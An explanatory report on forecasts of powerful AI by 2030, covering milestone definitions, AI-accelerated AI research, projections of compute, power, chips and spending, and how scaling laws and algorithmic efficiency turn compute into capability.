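# Forecasts of powerful AI by 2030 and of AI that speeds up its own research

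## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to follow it

Forecasts of powerful AI are estimates of when computer systems will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and of how fast the technology will advance until then. They come from surveys of researchers, from prediction platforms and from mathematical models. Most forecasts from 2026 include two claims. The first is that more computing power and better training methods will produce very powerful AI by about 2030. The second is that AI will do a growing share of the research that improves AI, which will speed up progress.

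Either claim could be true without the other, though people often make them together. Even if AI contributed nothing to research, developers could still buy more chips each year, their staff could still find better methods, and powerful AI could still arrive by 2030. Some well-known forecasts don't rely on AI speeding up research. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, for example, estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, then projected when developers would have that much. Tom Davidson's later model added a feedback term: AI takes over research tasks, so powerful AI arrives sooner. The AI Futures Project included such a term in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which followed its scenario *AI 2027*. When the group reduced the help it expected from AI before coding is fully automated, that change alone made one of its median dates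 about two years later.

The opposite combination, faster research without AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive work), has been easier to picture since November 2026, when the research nonprofit METR published its findings from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's pace of progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the gain to AI. People remained in charge of the work, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise took METR's conclusion to be that AI cannot yet make the most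 important contributions to model training on its own. A tool that doubles the speed of AI research may still be unable to practise law or run a hospital. A doubling is also not enough to show a self-sustaining loop, in which each gain would have to lead to the next quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### How developers make a model

A model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and feeds the network an enormous quantity of text. The network predicts the next fragment of text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of repetitions, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, which requires a good deal of reasoning and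 knowledge of grammar and facts, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to one variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this variety, a program can check the answer automatically, for example by verifying a proof or running tests on code.

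Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question. A model often does better if it writes out pages of working first, or makes several attempts and keeps the best, than if it answers at once. This makes each question more expensive to answer but doesn't change the model's weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need, year by year, to reach the same performance. Many forecasts project effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

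### What the research staff do

A researcher at an AI company has an idea, perhaps a new mixture of training data or a change to the way the network learns. She writes the code for a trial, waits for a share of the company's chips, fixes whatever breaks, and reads the results. The harder part is judging whether the improvement is real or just noise, whether it will hold in a model a hundred times larger, and what to try next, given that her colleagues can't use the chips while she is using them.

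The AI Futures Project divides this labour into coding, which turns ideas into trials, and "research taste", which means setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste determines how much the company learns per trial, and it matters more when experiment compute, the computing power a company reserves for trials, is scarce. The division is crude, with no obvious place for the people who negotiate for data or keep a cluster running, but it is useful because a machine can check code more readily than taste. Code comes with tests, while a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Salvaggio's doubts about self-improvement rest largely on this difference.

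### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The idea of a loop is older than any of these methods. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

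The first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, but "explosion" doesn't follow from "could design better machines", because his premises don't specify how much better each generation would be or how much effort it would take. If each improvement were smaller and took more effort than the last, the machines could keep improving without an explosion. Good's loop also begins with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, whereas the present argument begins with systems that still need human supervisors.

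Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and imagined a "seed AI" that would start the process. The phrase now has a weak sense and a strong one. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses it for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. An earlier RAND report with the same lead author, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), also uses a strong sense, requiring systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. AI already writes most new code at several leading companies, which is enough to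 say that recursive self-improvement has begun in the weak sense but not in the strong one. According to the October RAND paper, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A company uses one model to help build another, with people, chips and fresh data in between, so the model isn't rewriting itself. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where repetition ends in noise. That is a fair warning about self-improvement in the strong sense, but it has less force against the weak sense, in which people keep redirecting the work.

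### The milestones side by side

"Powerful AI" is Anthropic's term for systems whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more exactly before disputing the company's predicted date. Other forecasters have written their own tests.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The institute surveys a standing panel of specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. The AI Futures Project avoids the term AGI where it can and uses a sequence of narrower milestones.

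| Milestone | What the system must do | What would count as arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | More than half the institute's panel agrees that such a system exists and is commercially available |
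| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | As a single system, pass a conversation test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and learn an Atari game | A demonstration, or a credible statement from the developer |
| General AI (Metaculus) | As a single system, pass a long adversarial conversation test, assemble a model car by robot, and score highly on broad knowledge and programming tests | The same |
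| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Do all of a leading AI company's coding, using 5% of its compute | With AI coders alone, the company would move as fast as with human coders alone |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, SAR (AI Futures Project) | Meet the coding test and also supply the research taste, using 1% of compute | The AI's taste is worth as much as a human staff who are all as good as the company's best researcher |
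| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |

Automated Coder and SAR concern one kind of work at one kind of company, so both could arrive while AI remained poor at much else. TED-AI implies roughly the abilities of a SAR, cost aside, because AI research is among the things top experts do. The Metaculus questions do not fit this sequence. An AI that could do every remote job in the country would still fail the "general" test if no robot could assemble the car. A system might also pass all the "weakly general" tests and still be unable to do any job for a week.

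The AI Futures tests are also milder than the group's shorthand for them suggests. The group describes SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it more plainly as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This compares AI alone with people alone. The two together might still do better than either, in which case human researchers would keep their jobs for a while. Companies are unlikely to dismiss their staff as an experiment, so someone will have to judge from indirect evidence whether AI has reached this point.

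"Superintelligence" is used even more loosely. The AI Futures Project places it well above TED-AI, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) applies the word to SAR and TED-AI.

Forecasters also differ in which stage of a technology they are forecasting. In their forecasting report, Sarma and colleagues distinguish the point when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on the economy. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Productivity gains across US manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after electrification, though software spreads faster than electrical wiring. The gap between the first two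 stages is already visible, since the models behind the speed-up that METR examined were unreleased, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts only systems that are on sale.

### How wording moved a date by 69 years

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of published AI researchers for the group AI Impacts. They asked by what year there would be an even chance that unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task, and the median answer was 2047. They asked the same question about all human occupations becoming fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116.

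The median date for automating every occupation is later than the median date for machines beating people at every task. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by treating full automation as a matter of economic deployment as well as capability, but an occupation is "automatable" if a machine could do it, whether or not anyone has installed one. A likelier explanation is that respondents picture a particular surgeon or teacher with all her responsibilities when asked about an "occupation", and something small and separable when asked about a "task", though the medians aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

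The gap is more than five times the size of the survey's most discussed change, the move in the "every task" median from 2060 to 2047 within a single year. Even with the definition fixed, answers shift by ten to fifteen years depending on whether researchers are asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year at which it reaches a given probability.

Even careful summaries can confuse different definitions of powerful AI. The RAND forecasting report, which language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, mostly gives 2047 as the date for machines that outperform people at every task. One passage mistakenly gives the same date for machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard that comes from an older survey.

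### Checks to make on any forecast

It helps to read the milestone's full wording first, because a summary may not match it. The Forecasting Research Institute's main text compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote on the same page describes this as a comparison with top human performance.

Understanding a forecast also requires knowing its probability and the event that probability refers to. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80%. If the panel's medians are treated as one person's forecast, they imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance by some year between 2050 and 2065. Describing a forecast in words can also leave the probability unclear. Lifland and colleagues wrote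 that SAR would "likely" arrive in 2027, while Mowshowitz, looking at the same news, put the chance below 50%, though not far below.

Forecasters sometimes don't state the conditions their forecasts depend on. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing development. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its authors had assumed they did not. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update restates this condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who expects such a slowdown would therefore expect later dates than the ones forecast.

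The last thing to check is the date of the statement, meaning the day the forecasters made up their minds. The institute's panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, so its answers don't reflect METR's November findings. The AI Futures authors changed their forecasts substantially between August and November.

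## Projecting compute, money, chips and power to 2030

To project training compute, a forecaster picks a recent large training run, multiplies its compute by a yearly growth rate, and then checks whether anyone could build, power and pay for that much compute. Fast and slow forecasts differ mostly on these checks, and the spending figures from 2026 are relevant to several of them.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind a chip performs during training. The notation 5e26 means a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

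### From one training run to 2030

Leading developers now rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from chips and time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful guide because its details are public. According to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at the precision Meta used, so running at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 1e26 operations (FLOP). The training run used 4e25 FLOP, or 40% of that.

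In February 2025 the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Epoch AI rates at about 200,000 "H100 equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power. A site that size running for 72 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 5e26 FLOP (our calculation), which is a reasonable starting figure for 2025. This could easily be off by a factor of two, but that is only six months of growth when compute grows 4x a year.

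The growth rate matters much more. Epoch AI used 4x a year for training compute in 2024, and a year later its *AI in 2030* put the rate since 2010 at 4x to 5x. The hardware has grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the same rate for the combined power of all AI chips sold each quarter since 2024. Training runs can outgrow the hardware for a while if developers make them longer or give them a larger share of the world's chips.

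If the largest training run grows 4x a year from 5e26 FLOP in 2025, it would be about 1,000x larger in 2030, or about 5e29 FLOP. At 5x a year it would be about 3,100x larger, or about 1.6e30 FLOP, and at 2.5x a year about 98x larger, or about 5e28 FLOP. The fastest growth rate is twice the slowest, and after five years it leads to a run 32 times as large.

### The 2024 study of physical limits

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could technically grow 4x a year until 2030 and estimated four limits on that growth. It mostly did not consider whether anyone would pay for it.

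| Limit | Supply that Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | The equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (fragments of text) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
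| Latency | The shortest time in which chips can complete each training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Latency, the least familiar of these constraints, limits how much training a company can fit into a given number of months, however many chips it owns. A network learns in steps, each of which has to wait for the one before, and larger models need more steps. Developers can feed in more text per step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model less and less.

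Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It found that power would most likely be the first constraint, followed by chips. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so the increase in scale from GPT-4 would be as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The power estimate starts from Meta's training run on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's power, or 6 GW.

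To see whether one company could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 GW for the run.

The same conversion works for the three projections from 5e26. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, so each projection can also be given a rough price. All the figures in the table below are calculated this way.

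| Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 | Power needed | Up-front cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 5e28 FLOP | 1.4 GW | $50 billion |
| 4x | 5e29 FLOP | 14.5 GW | $550 billion |
| 5x | 1.6e30 FLOP | 44 GW | $1.7 trillion |

If training compute grows 4x a year from its current level, a training run in 2030 will need nearly twice the 8 GW Epoch AI thought likely, because the study's trend line passes through only about 2e26 FLOP in 2025. Growth of 5x a year would require nearly all of the 45 GW at the top of the study's range. A forecaster who extends the historical growth rate without calculating the power required can easily assume more power than anyone expects to be available.

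### The 2025 report

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, though the conclusions are Epoch AI's own. The report projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion and drawing gigawatts of power. That cost is little more than a third of the $550 billion in the table for the same increase, which shows how much depends on assumptions about future chips. The report's case for such spending is that AI able to automate a good part of the economy's work would be worth trillions of dollars. It lists three things that could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how AI is developed, such as the automation of research.

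A footnote in the report allows another check on the growth rate. The largest training runs of 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while they were under way, and Epoch AI expected the installed stock to grow 2.3x a year. From these figures, we can calculate that runs growing 4x a year would occupy about 40% of the stock by 2030, and runs growing 5x a year would need an impossible 120%. If runs also lengthened by 20% a year, as they had since 2010, they would need fewer chips at once, and the shares would fall to 16% and 49%. A single company might conceivably get 16% of the world's AI chips for one model, but 49% is much harder to believe, so 5x looks too fast unless chip production speeds up.

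### What companies built in 2026

Production sped up for a time. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents sold, about 13 million of them that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If yearly sales keep growing 2.5x, the total will pass 100 million during 2027 (calculated from these figures). In 2024 Epoch AI thought developers could have 100 million for training by 2030, and that estimate does not look too high.

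Spending has risen steeply, though more slowly than computing power, because chips deliver more computing power per dollar each year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies' guidance for the full year totals between $720 billion and $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Not all of this money goes to AI, and little of it goes to training.

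The largest sites are growing too. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus was drawing 280 MW in June 2025. The power record for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Growth at that rate from 280 MW would bring the record close to 1 GW by the end of 2026. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, because chips are improving as well. That is faster than the older trend of 2.5x a year but slower than 4x.

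OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had a total power of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Internally it forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The 2024 study put the largest company at about 10 GW in 2030 (a third of 30 GW), so OpenAI would reach that level three years early if it meets its plan. This suggests that the study was too cautious about power, although OpenAI's total includes the chips that serve its users and the 2027 figure is only a plan.

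Shortages show up mainly in prices. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI links to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, has risen from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63%. Epoch AI had already said in 2024 that chip production was being held back by this memory and by the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

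Delays are harder to measure. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because of late "third party capacity deliveries", as Fitzgerald notes, but that phrase could cover grid connections, construction or equipment. The grid is a problem in some places. Colossus used mobile generators because the local network couldn't supply enough power. The most recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, so a company that wants one for 2030 needed to start by about 2025.

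### Who is paying

Anthropic's finances are better documented, because the company reported them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Even at the slower rate, revenue would grow 4.7x in a year (arithmetic), slightly faster than the company's spending on compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 4x a year. But Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones.

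OpenAI's figures mostly come from unnamed sources. One person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) said its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second. OpenAI declined to comment. The two companies count revenue differently, so their totals aren't exactly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cites people familiar with the matter who said annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. They blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

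Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic would need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion (arithmetic).

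The large technology companies that own most of the data centres are also near the limit of what they can fund from income. Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and together with Microsoft they lost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Bank of America estimates that the biggest data-centre owners could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and end up about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

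Borrowing can fill such gaps. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of loans worth nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Investors lent $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments go towards the debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

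That was in August, before the sell-off, and the loans cover less than 6% of Anthropic's commitments (arithmetic). Google guarantees many of the data-centre leases, so part of the safety depends on Google, whose own cash flow has since turned negative. But Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering, the largest ever. Money looks sufficient for the next year or two, but whether it will be sufficient in 2029 depends on future revenue.

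### Reasons to expect slower growth

The most serious objection to 4x growth is about the size of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would then hold about 80% within five years and could gain little more by increasing their share.

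After that they could grow only as fast as global chip production, and Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year. That investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, equivalent to about 3% of US GDP. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, equivalent to roughly a quarter of current US GDP.

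Only AI that greatly accelerated economic growth could pay for that, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The fast forecast is therefore somewhat circular, because revenue from powerful AI has to fund the compute that makes AI powerful. Each generation of models could fund the next, so this isn't a fallacy, but the revenue has to arrive on time. If customers adopted AI a year late, that would matter even if the models were as good as expected.

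*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, is more pessimistic. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about the time developers run out of natural text. An increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. Growth of 4x a year would fall to about 1.5x. If that happened at the end of 2028, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 7e28 FLOP instead of 5e29 (arithmetic). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, also expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

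A slowdown of this kind would still leave developers with a lot of compute, since a training run of 7e28 FLOP is 140 times as large as the largest of 2025. Epoch AI also argues that there would be no "wall", because flat spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years and the chips would keep improving. Better algorithms would help too, though how much they would help has to be estimated separately.

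Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and larger model. If a developer can get a better model from a smaller run, the size of the largest run may stop rising steadily even when chips are plentiful. GPT-5 is only weak evidence of a slowdown in compute, though, because OpenAI's total grew from about 400,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025. Final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on compute for research and development, according to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A forecaster should therefore follow a company's total compute as well as its largest run.

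### How the projection could go wrong unnoticed

A late data centre is the easiest failure to see from outside. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so forecasters can compare opening dates with the original plans. If training compute grows 4x a year, a one-year delay at every large site would reduce the 2030 training run from 5e29 FLOP to about 1.3e29 (arithmetic).

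Companies could also move chips from training to serving users, which satellite images would not show. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If training's share halved once, a trend of 4x growth a year would be delayed by only six months. A steady decline would matter more. If the share shrank by a fifth every year, 4x annual growth in total compute would become 3.2x growth in training compute, and the 2030 run would use about 1.7e29 FLOP (arithmetic). Companies have a reason to make this shift, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

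Spending totals can hide a shortfall in compute, because memory and rented chips are getting more expensive and a company can spend more without getting more. Chip shipments, counted in H100 equivalents, are a safer measure. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI after a poorly received model are weak evidence that the money is running out. A company cancelling or renegotiating its data-centre contracts would be stronger evidence.

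The largest data centers take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, so the projects of 2026 will mostly determine how much compute exists in 2028. Whether a training run of 5e29 FLOP is possible in 2030 depends on construction that will not begin until about 2028.

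## Converting compute and better algorithms into capability

To estimate what a training run of 5e29 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would produce, forecasters use a formula that relates the size of a run to how well the resulting model predicts text. They then adjust for better methods and judge what a model that predicts text that well could do. The formula has held up well, but nobody has a reliable way to make the final judgement.

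### What a larger run buys

Researchers call the error that pretraining reduces the "loss". It is low when the model gives a high probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The constant, 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the dataset grows.

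Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also uses this convention. Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it took about 6e23 FLOP. The table below starts from Chinchilla and splits each tenfold increase in compute evenly between a larger model and more data. All its figures are calculated from the formula.

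| Training compute | Loss | Loss above the 1.69 floor | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 FLOP | 1.937 | 0.247 | |
| 6e24 FLOP | 1.865 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 6e25 FLOP | 1.814 | 0.124 | 0.051 |
| 6e26 FLOP | 1.778 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

The compute in the last row is about that of the largest training runs of 2025. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so each successive increase yields a smaller gain but costs ten times as much.

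When a developer balances model size and data well, the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.154. Halving that loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of −0.093 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With that exponent, halving it takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The general shape of the law is much better established than the amount of compute needed for any particular improvement.

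### Effective compute

A better method reaches the same loss with less compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a developer who uses as much compute as before gets a model that would previously have needed three times as much. Forecasters count this saving as extra effective compute.

If training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year, or about 20,000x over four years (12⁴ = 20,736). Larger runs account for a factor of 256 and better methods for a factor of 81.

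The efficiency figure is by far the less certain of the two. Researchers consider both 2x and 10x a year plausible. The four-year total would be about 4,100 times at the lower rate and about 2.6 million times at the higher rate.

### How fast methods improve

Nobody outside the companies can observe efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from models' known or estimated compute, release dates and performance. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before reasoning models appeared, so it describes past progress better than the current rate.

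In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models within Llama families, which Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only compute varies within a family, so they could use the models' scores to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed the remaining improvement among leading models to better methods.

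This gave a central estimate of 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only three model families with four models each. The Llama 2 family implies about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 about 20x, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

One of the highest estimates, Aaron Scher's median of 16x a year, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. It can fall very quickly because later developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation can't take the field past its best existing model. A forecaster who multiplied 16x by the growth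 of the largest training runs would be applying a catch-up rate to frontier models.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pretraining, from historical language models |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 1x to 50x | Leading models on combined benchmarks, mostly pretraining |
| Scher (2025) | 16x median | 2x to 200x around his overall guess of 20x | Reaching an existing capability with less compute |
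| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | | Selected innovations from 2012 to 2023, from small experiments and extrapolation |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x | Public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, in small models |

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is about 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of his critics, Parker Whitfill, argues that the 2024 method could overstate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

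### A few large innovations or many small ones

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho's 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023.

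The researchers traced most of the missing gain to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Because the advantage grew with scale, they extended the trend to the amounts of compute used in 2023 and estimated a gain of 352x. A better balance between model size and data, which developers adopted after Chinchilla, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360x that the study could reconstruct.

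If that is right, much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries came from developers using the same few ideas in ever larger training runs. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same added refinement, improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to plain transformers.

However, the conclusion extrapolates from LSTM experiments below 1e17 FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale.

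Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers gained more from cleaner and more targeted training text than from new algorithms. Patel and Han tested the idea by training small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text datasets, dating from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data made training 12x more efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7x more efficient. Together they gave about 15x (1.57x a year for six years), far less than the 44x expected if the two gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined innovations.

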